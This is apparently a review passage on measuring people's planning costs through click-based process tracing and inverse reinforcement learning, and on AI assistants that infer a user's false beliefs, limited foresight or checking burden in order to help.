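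The data do not rule out a modest dislike of errors, uncertainty about time, incomplete learning or a personal habit of caution. Habit probably plays some part, because people who set high thresholds in one block of the pigeon task also tended to do so in the next, even when the penalty changed (a correlation of 0.68). Varying the pay for correct answers while leaving errors unpenalized would help isolate the dislike of errors. If people speed up when the pay rises, they probably have a reason to avoid errors that the experimenter left out of the reward.

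## Measuring the cost of thinking when people plan

A response time shows how long someone thought before choosing, but not what they thought about. This is a serious gap in the study of planning, where people have to work out where a series of steps will lead. A driver who takes the best of eight routes may have compared all eight, or may have considered only one and been lucky. The choice is the same either way, so researchers can't tell from it whether the driver finds planning easy or tiring.

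Researchers can learn more by process tracing, which means recording the steps of a decision, such as clicks, eye movements or response times, as well as the final choice. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) studies planning by adapting the earlier task of choosing between bets with hidden payoffs. In its game, a cartoon spider walks three steps through a web. Every stop hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and the player can click on stops to reveal them before setting off. Each click brings a three-second wait, which stands in for the effort of thinking about that stop. There are only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so researchers can learn far more about how someone planned from the clicks than from the route.

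### When one more click pays

Besides choosing a route, the player has to decide after every click whether to click again, and where. Callaway and colleagues treat this as a decision problem of its own. The player's state of knowledge, b, consists of the rewards revealed so far. The player can stop and walk the route that looks best, or click once more at a price of c points. If the player handles the rest of the search as well as possible, the state is worth

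V(b) = max{ R(b), −c + 𝔼[V(b′)] }

Here R(b) is the expected reward of the route that looks best now, b′ is the state of knowledge after the best next click, and 𝔼 averages over what that click might reveal. The player should stop clicking when R(b) is the larger of the two.

For example, suppose a smaller web has only two routes, left and right, with two stops each. Each stop is equally likely to hide −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, so an unopened stop is worth 0 on average. If the player clicks on the first stop on the left and finds 5 or 10, they will go left. If they find a loss, they will go right, which is still worth 0 on average. The click raises the expected reward from 0 to (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75, so it is worth making if the fee is below 3.75 points.

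Suppose the click reveals a 5. If the player then opens the first stop on the right, only a 10 would make them switch routes, for a gain of 5. Without any further clicks, the second click is worth 5/4 = 1.25. But it might also reveal another 5, which would leave the routes tied and make a third click worth 3.75. If each click costs 1.75, that possibility adds (3.75 − 1.75)/4 = 0.5, which raises the second click's value to 1.75, equal to its cost. If clicks cost any less, the player should click again.

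If the first click reveals a 10, no single further click can improve the choice, because the right-hand route could at best draw level. Searching on then pays only if clicks are cheap enough to make several of them, which means a price below about 0.98. (Finding −5 has the same effect as finding 5, and −10 the same as 10.) An analyst can turn this around and work out the price from the point where a player stops:

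| What the player does | Price of a click, in points |
|---|---|
| Never clicks | Above 3.75 |
| Clicks once, then always stops | 1.75 to 3.75 |
| Clicks again after a 5 but not after a 10 | 0.98 to 1.75 |
| Clicks again after either | Below 0.98 |

These ranges assume that the player knows what the stops can hide and never clicks or stops clicking by accident. Like an attention cost inferred from a single task, they measure the cost of thinking only relative to how much the player cares about the reward.

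### How close people come to the best search

In the first experiment by Callaway and colleagues, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average they earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than someone clicking at random. The best strategy is usually to explore whichever route looks most promising so far, and people did this with 82 percent of their clicks, compared with 52 percent for random clicking.

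Callaway and colleagues then fitted a penalty per click to each person and compared the resulting optimal strategy with 48 models built from simpler rules. These models combined three orders of search with various rules for giving up, such as stopping once a route is good enough. Each model was tested on rounds not used to fit it. The optimal strategy predicted the clicks best overall, but it was the best model for only 45 people, and some version of "explore the most promising route" was best for 41. The two are hard to tell apart in this web because they produce nearly the same clicks.

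The second experiment separated them by changing where large gains and losses could appear. When they could appear only at the first stop on each route, the best strategy was to check all the first stops. When they could appear only at the last stop, it was best to follow one route to its end before looking at another. People changed their search order accordingly, which the optimal strategy predicts but no single simple rule does. In a third experiment, players could click on any stop at any time, and they usually looked at the end first when the largest rewards were there. In seven of the eight settings that Callaway and colleagues tried, the optimal strategy predicted clicks better than the best combination of simpler rules.

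The researchers had predicted these changes before running the experiments, but the setting was easy. Players learned which rewards were possible, passed a quiz on them, practiced, and could see everything they had revealed. Callaway and colleagues say it is unclear whether people plan as well in more complex problems or when they have to rely on memory.

People also departed from the best strategy in consistent ways. When deciding whether to stop planning, they paid too little attention to how far the leading route was ahead of the next best. They also preferred to click on locations in the order the spider would reach them. When large rewards were equally likely everywhere, 92 percent of clicks in the third experiment followed this order, compared with 76 percent for the optimal strategy. This preference hardly reduced their earnings. But in a fourth experiment, where people planned a road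 trip by typing city names to see hotel prices, the optimal strategy predicted their behavior best only after the researchers added the preference to it.

Callaway and colleagues suggest that thinking about steps out of order takes extra effort. This is plausible because in daily life people often can't tell where they might end up until they have imagined the first step. But the researchers proposed this idea after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

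### Estimating one person's planning costs

If the cost of a click differs between people, it could measure how costly each person finds planning. Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the Costs of Planning*, proposed inferring this cost from people's clicks by inverse reinforcement learning. They suggested that a high cost of considering future outcomes might explain both present bias and acting without any plan.

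The fullest version is a dissertation by Felso (2024), *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*. It gives each person five costs: one for every click, one that grows with how many steps ahead the stop is, one for moving the mouse, and two for searching out of order, either forward from the start or backward from the end. In Felso's web the largest rewards are at the end, so it is best to look there first. Someone who looks only at the nearest stops will seem to have a high cost of looking ahead.

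Felso first simulated 122 people with known costs and tried to recover those costs from 20 rounds per person. The correlation between true and estimated costs was 0.77 for looking ahead and 0.54 for clicking in general, and the other three correlations were between 0.69 and 0.88. These correlations are high enough to rank people roughly, if people plan as the model assumes.

The harder test used 335 real people and costs that Felso imposed. Players had to wait after each click, and the wait could depend on how far ahead they had looked. In one condition, it was 7 seconds for a stop one step away, 12 seconds for two steps and 17 seconds for three. Everyone also played 15 rounds without waits so that Felso could account for the costs they already had.

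| Imposed cost | Variation explained by the estimates | High and low costs told apart (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking further ahead | 13% | 70% |
| Every click | None | 51% |

The estimated cost of looking ahead explained only about 2 percent of the variation by itself. Felso reached 13 percent by combining the estimates of all five costs and of each person's randomness, with and without waits. The estimates therefore contain some information about the cost of looking ahead, but too little to diagnose an individual.

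The experiment itself caused part of the problem. The waits cut the average number of clicks from 3.6 to 1.7 per round, but a longer wait for every click didn't reduce clicking any further, so the method had little to detect. Felso also knew the imposed costs only in seconds. Two people may mind the same wait very differently, and an accurate method should then give them different costs.

To save computation, Felso also valued each click as if the player would stop right after it, although a model of this kind predicted people's clicks poorly in the experiments by Callaway and colleagues. In the two-route web, this shortcut values a second click after a 5 at 1.25 points, but the click can be worth making at prices up to 1.75. After a 10, the shortcut values the click at zero, so an analyst would have to attribute any further search to randomness, even though it might be sensible when the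 price per click is low.

The five costs are also hard to tell apart. Stops further ahead were further away on the screen, so a player who avoided them may have disliked either thinking ahead or moving the mouse. When Felso fitted the same kind of model to all 122 real players, the one with all five costs did best. When each player could have a different kind, that model was best for almost none of them, and models with a single cost, either for moving the mouse or for every click, were best for about a third. Differences in what players value could also explain their behavior. Adding impatience and a dislike of risk to the model improved its fit, although simulated players with those traits didn't behave like the real ones.

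### Whether clicking costs what thinking costs

Clicking differs from thinking because a click gives the player a new fact, while much of planning consists of working out what follows from facts one already knows. Someone who thinks easily but hates waiting would have a high cost per click and a low cost of thinking. The screen also keeps every revealed reward visible, so someone with a poor memory might plan well in the game but badly when cooking.

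Callaway and colleagues reply that people search in much the same way when nothing is hidden. In earlier studies without clicks, people also explored promising routes first and gave up on a branch after a large loss. Players tended to click in travel order even though the game didn't require it, which suggests that they were planning as they ordinarily do. These are good reasons to think that clicks show the order in which people plan, but they don't show that the charge for a click matches the mental effort of a thought.

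If the game measures a general cost of planning, its estimates should help predict how people plan elsewhere. Felso gave the game and a set of questionnaires to 710 people. After Felso controlled for age, gender and IQ, the estimated costs did not help predict what people reported about their planning, impulsivity or psychiatric symptoms. This result has several possible explanations, because people don't always describe their own planning accurately and nobody had checked whether a person's estimated costs stay the same from day to day. A better test would use a person's estimated costs from the clicking game to predict how far ahead they look in a game where all the information is visible.

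### When a false belief ends the search

A player may also stop early because they expect to find little. Suppose a click costs a player 2 points' worth of effort in the two-route web, but they think the stops hide only −5, −2.5, 2.5 or 5. The first click then seems worth (2.5 + 5)/4 = 1.88 points, so they never click. An analyst who assumes the player knows the real rewards will conclude that a click costs them more than 3.75 points, nearly twice the true figure.

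This mistake should fade, because the player sees the real rewards while walking through the web. Felso did not tell players what the stops could hide, and therefore used only the last 20 of 40 rounds. Players who later got a question about the game wrong had similar estimated costs to those who got everything right, and the model fitted them about as well. That is reassuring, although four multiple-choice questions may miss a lot of confusion.

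Other false beliefs can persist no matter how many rounds people play. Among the 710 people, older players seemed to find looking ahead slightly more costly (a correlation of 0.11). When Felso removed the 41 players who only ever searched forward from the start, the correlation fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Felso suggests that some of these 41 may have thought they had to click in the order in which the spider walks. A player who believed this would never try clicking at the end first and so would never learn that it was allowed, and the misunderstanding would appear in the model as a cost of thinking ahead.

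As with the shoppers, telling players the facts would help separate false beliefs from costs. An experimenter could also have everyone open a stop at the far end during practice, so that nobody could think doing so was against the rules.

### Inferring limited planning from actions alone

Most planning can't be recorded as clicks, so researchers have also tried to infer its limits from people's actions. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2020), people had to bring a simulated farm to a target state by adjusting nutrients, herbicides and pesticides. Models that planned only one step ahead, included only some of the connections between these variables, or did both described people's behavior better than a model of perfect control. The experimenters set the goal, so they did not have to infer what people wanted.

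Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, make a similar assumption about driving. In their model, a driver picks a few objects to consider, such as a parked car or a patch of ice, and plans as if nothing else were there. Each object takes mental effort to consider, so ignoring one is sensible if the plan works almost as well without it. Drivers also have habits of attention, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice. The researchers take the driver's rewards as known and infer these habits from the route.

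They tested the method only on simulated drivers. On a small grid, the method accurately recovered the drivers' tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers considered the cars regardless of their habits, so their tendency to notice or ignore parked cars rarely affected their routes. In ten scenes from recorded traffic, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three other habits of attention.

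Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether an analyst could explain inattention by differences in values. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a standard model of a fully attentive driver with an added reward for driving on ice between cones. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Limited attention can therefore produce behavior that a simple change in values doesn't reproduce. But this result depends on keeping the rewards simple. A formula from Cao and colleagues implies that rewards that can differ freely from place to place could match how often the driver took each action in each place. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

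Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer rewards and limited planning together from the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method first learns one reward function and several policies that pursue it. The policies differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly before relying on a learned estimate of the rest. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation, such as being close to a car. The researchers interpret these weights as a sign of how far ahead people were looking.

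They checked how often each method's first guess matched what people did in episodes it had not seen:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no rewards or planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

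Letting foresight vary improved the predictions, especially on the highway. In the crossing task, a version with fixed foresight achieved more than half of the gain over the standard method. Copying people's actions gave the most accurate predictions, so accurate prediction does not prove that people planned as the model describes. Choosing among several policies in every situation also makes a model more flexible, which could improve the fit even if the policies differed in something other than foresight.

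Kim and colleagues narrow the range of rewards that could fit the behavior by assuming that a person's rewards stay the same while foresight changes. The rewards they inferred correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better, so the assumption about foresight changed the inferred rewards little in these tasks, although both methods could still be wrong.

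The evidence that the method recovers foresight is also partial. When the researchers simulated new behavior from the learned policies, they could accurately rank people by how much their foresight changed near a car (a correlation of 0.90). Because this test held the rewards and policies fixed, it can't show that the method separates values from foresight. On the highway, estimates of this change agreed only weakly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues propose putting the same people under time pressure. If the inferred foresight became shorter while the inferred rewards stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that the method can tell the two apart.

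## Assistants that must diagnose a user's mistake

Misjudging how far ahead someone plans leads a researcher to describe that person wrongly, and it may also lead an AI assistant to give the wrong help. A user with a false belief needs information, one who finds a problem too hard to think through needs a hint or fewer options, and one who simply wants something unusual needs no correction.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

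Suppose an office worker spends 12 minutes every week sorting a list of clients by hand, when a built-in tool would take 2. The worker may wrongly believe that the tool erases the original list. Or they may know it is safe, but forget the settings each week and find working them out as tiring as 15 minutes of sorting. Or they may like reading through the names, and consider that worth 15 minutes of their time.

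An assistant could explain that the tool is safe, fill in the settings, or sort the list without asking. Each of the first two takes the worker a minute to read. The table shows how many minutes the worker gains each week:

| Why the worker sorts by hand | Assistant explains the tool is safe | Assistant fills in the settings | Assistant sorts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | +9 | −1 | +10 |
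| Thinking cost | −1 | +9 | +10 |
| Likes reading the names | −1 | −1 | −5 |

If the assistant explains the tool's safety to the worker who can't remember the settings, it wastes a minute and the worker misses a gain of 9 minutes. If the assistant then decides that this worker must enjoy sorting by hand and stops offering help, the worker misses a gain of 7.5 hours over 50 weeks.

If the three reasons are equally likely, sorting without asking gains 5 minutes on average, and knowing the reason would raise the gain only to 6.7. But suppose reading the names is worth 40 minutes because that is how the worker notices overdue accounts. Sorting without asking then loses this worker 30 minutes, and the average becomes a loss of 3.3. Offering the explanation and the settings together still gains 4.7 minutes on average. An assistant therefore needs a diagnosis when it acts on the user's behalf or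 when its suggestions take a lot of effort to check, but not when its offers are quick to read and easy to decline.

### Correcting for a false belief about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built an assistant for people who misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls. In one simulation, a user steers a dot toward a target with four keys. Each press changes the dot's speed by 0.01 per step, but the user thinks each press moves the dot by 0.01 and then the dot stops. After five presses to the right, the user would expect the dot to have stopped 0.05 from its start. It is actually 0.10 away and still moving, so the user tends to overshoot.

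The assistant first watches the user attempt tasks with known goals. It then looks for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely, as in inverse rational control, except that it already knows the rewards. One task would not be enough, because a user who believed every key led straight to the target might press any of them. With several tasks that have different targets, the same beliefs have to explain the user's behavior in all of them.

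The assistant can later help the user pursue a goal without knowing what that goal is. It works out where the user expects each key press to lead, then takes the action whose actual result comes closest to that expectation.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, people crashed often, and their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. With help, they succeeded significantly more often, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

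The assistance clearly worked, but this does not prove that the players held a false belief, because it also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Pausing the game between actions would give players time to think without changing the physics, so it should help players who know the real physics more than players with a false belief about it. The assistant also used a model fitted to earlier players, so it did not diagnose each player individually.

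Translating a user's commands does not correct the user's false belief about how the controls work. The method assumes that this belief stays fixed, so if the user later learned how the controls work, the assistant would alter commands that were already right.

In another simulation, the user's keys were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. A method that first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals could then infer their rewards accurately. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did much worse, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A real assistant might therefore need a practice session in which it tells the user what to aim for.

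### Inferring how long someone searches

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, explain mistakes by how long a person searches for a good action. They represent the person's thinking as an anytime algorithm, a calculation that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. The number of steps is the person's inference budget, β. The analyst can't observe it, and so averages over the possibilities:

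P(a | s) = Σ P(β | person) × P(a | s, R, β)

The sum runs over all budgets, and R is the reward function. Summing over budgets takes little extra computation, because a ten-step search also produces the results of every shorter search.

Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to search 2 or 10 steps ahead in a maze, and the best exit is 6 steps away. Someone who searches 10 steps ahead heads toward it 90 percent of the time. Someone who searches only 2 can't see it and heads toward it half the time. If the person turns the wrong way, the chance that they search only 2 steps ahead rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. If the exit were one step away, both would see it, so ignoring it would be stronger evidence about what the person wants. A model that attributes mistakes to random noise can't distinguish these cases, because it treats an error as equally likely whether the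 better option is easy or hard to find.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes and on records of people playing a language game and chess. In the language game, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about how the other will use or understand words. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue", for instance, if another patch is a more obvious purple. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted an agent's next move, the color a speaker meant, or a chess player's next move:

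| Task | No search | Rival model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated agents) | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Color descriptions (people, grouped by skill) | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Chess (people, grouped by rating) | 42.1% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

In the first two tasks, the rival model varies the amount of noise. In chess, it varies how much players rely on search instead of their first instinct. With people, the inferred budget improved on the rival by at most about half a percentage point, and it did slightly worse than noise when the researchers grouped the color games by difficulty instead of skill.

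In the color game, the inferred budgets suggest that the least successful pairs used words literally, while more successful pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The effect of time is the best evidence that the method measures thinking. The effect of the player's rating is harder to interpret. Jacob and colleagues modeled all players as evaluating positions the same way, so a strong player who judges positions better would seem to search for longer. An assistant using this model might give a weak player more time when the player needed to learn which positions are good.

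The method recovered the simulated agents' budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors in the mazes to the rewards it inferred, which are what an assistant most needs to get right. In chess they assumed that every player wanted to win, so the human chess data do not show whether the method can separate values from limits. They suggest that an assistant could give a short-sighted user a hint at the start of a maze, but they did not test any assistance.

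### Recognizing the goal behind a failed plan

People who plan only partway can make their goal impossible to reach. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) study a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can open only one door. An agent that needs two keys for a gem might use its only key on the first door and then be stuck at the second.

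In this model, the agent searches until its limited budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The observer considers many combinations of goal and partial plan, and drops those that stop matching what the agent does. The observer can work out these plans as the agent moves, without first calculating the best route to every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used mostly simulated agents, but also asked five people to complete the tasks. Three quarters of the way through, the method ranked the right goal first in 79 percent of people's attempts in the gem maze and 73 percent in a task where they stacked lettered blocks to spell words. The researchers warn that assistants with this ability could reduce people's autonomy, and say people should consent to such help.

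In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the model to include mistaken goals and actions. Someone spelling "pear" might aim for "paer" by mistake, bury a block they will need later, or drop a block in the wrong place. To test whether people make these distinctions, the researchers showed 18 people scripted agents in the gem maze and 27 people scripted agents in the word task, and asked what each agent was trying to do.

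When an agent used its key on the first of two doors to the red gem, people realized that it wanted the red gem. A model of a noisy but far-sighted agent instead gave more weight to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. After an agent in the word task spelled "paer", the same model rated "reap" as more likely because that word would take fewer moves. The full model's answers correlated closely with people's, at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word task. Removing limited planning from the model made it much worse at explaining judgments of mistaken plans in the maze, but made little difference in the word task, where agents corrected their bad plans within a move or two.

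People often inferred the goal without understanding the mistake, and they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 percent of the time. Inferring the goal may be enough for an assistant that fetches the missing key, but not for one that has to prevent the same mistake next time. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the agent and the observer agree about what is in the maze, so their model always attributes a wasted key to a failure to look ahead, even though the agent may have thought there was another key behind the door.

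### When forgetting produces the false belief

A false belief that comes from poor memory may return soon after someone corrects it. Zhu and colleagues, who built the agent that forgets which object it has seen in a maze, also trained an assistant for it. The assistant knows the right exit and uses the agent's movements to estimate the agent's memory. It can do nothing, remind the agent of the object for a small penalty, or tell the agent which way to go for a larger one.

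The agent has a fixed chance of forgetting the object at each step. If that chance is 40 percent, an agent reminded three steps before the turn has a 22 percent chance of still remembering the object when it gets there, compared with 60 percent if reminded one step before. If the chance of forgetting is 90 percent, even the later reminder leaves only a 10 percent chance of remembering.

The assistant learned to rarely help agents with good memories, to usually remind moderately forgetful ones just before the turn, and to mostly give directions to agents that forgot almost everything. An assistant that diagnosed only a false belief would have kept supplying information that the agent could not retain. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers had told the assistant that forgetting caused the mistakes.

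### Suggestions that are too hard to judge

A programmer may reject an AI assistant's large rewrite of their code because it is bad, or because checking it would take too long. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model this choice with the formula

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)]))

where ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change, d is how far it departs from the current version, and g(d) is the burden of checking it. The cost of each unit of that burden is ρ, and κ measures how decisively the user responds.

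Suppose κ = 1, g(d) = d², and the assistant proposes a change with d = 2. The change is worth 3 to one user, whose ρ is 1, so the total is 3 − 4 = −1. A second user can check the change without effort but values it at −1. Both users accept it 27 percent of the time. If the assistant instead proposes half the change, at half the value, the first user's total is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the second's is −0.5, so they accept 62 and 38 percent of the time. The assistant should offer the first user the change in two parts, which are easier to check than the whole, and stop proposing it to the second.

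Rejections can therefore be useful. The researchers prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about a user's ρ is one the user will probably reject. In their example, where ρ is 0.5 and the value of a change equals its distance, the most informative change has a distance of about 3, and the user accepts it about 17 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that considers what each answer would reveal before choosing its next proposal. When checking was hard, it led simulated users to their preferred result in 51.5 percent of trials. An assistant that also estimated how hard checking was, but looked only at the next answer, did so in 21.5 percent. When checking was easier, planning ahead did not help. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, and the assistant was not tested with people. A real programmer might also reject a good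 change because they wrongly think it will break something. The assistant would have to interpret that rejection as a sign that the change has low value or is hard to check.

### Teaching people to plan

An assistant can also try to improve the user's thinking. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor for the game in which players click to reveal rewards before moving a spider through a web. In their main version, the largest rewards were at the end of each route, so the best strategy was to look there first. After a poor click, the tutor imposed a delay and showed which clicks would have been better.

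The researchers tested the tutor with people. In the scores below, 0 is what someone would earn by choosing routes at random, and 100 is the best achievable score or an estimate of it. Each column is a separate experiment.

| Feedback during training | Same game | Larger task, at once | Larger task, a day later | Planning a road trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On how they planned | 94 | 75 | 81 | 52 |
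| On the moves they chose | 74 | 57 | 49 | 49 |
| None | 77 | 58 | 58 | 44 |

Feedback on planning helped considerably, and the benefit lasted at least a day. It carried over less well to the road trip, where the advantage over feedback on moves was not statistically significant. In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy where it was not especially effective. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the tutor taught people a strategy but not when to use it.

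The tutor does not determine why a player clicked in the wrong place. Some players may not have known a better strategy, and others may have thought, as Felso suspected, that they had to click in the order the spider walks. Showing them the best click would help both groups. But the tutor accounts only for the $1 fee per click, so it would also penalize a player who sensibly stopped early because further clicks took too much effort.

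### Comparing explanations for the same user

The assistant that learns from rejected proposals compares two explanations for the same user, low value and the effort of checking, but only in simulation. None of these systems compares a false belief with limited computation as rival explanations of one user's mistake. The forgetful agent has both a false belief and limited computation, but its assistant assumes from the start that one causes the other.

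An assistant could compare the explanations by offering help that would work under only one of them. If someone in the gem maze is about to waste a key on a door, the assistant could say that there are no other keys. Someone who was counting on another key would then change their plan, but someone who knew the number of keys and had not looked ahead would not. If the person still went to the door, the assistant could point out that they would need the key later. Someone who ignored both messages might want a different gem.

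It could also ask how many keys the person thinks are left. The question might make the person think again, but for an assistant that would be a good result.
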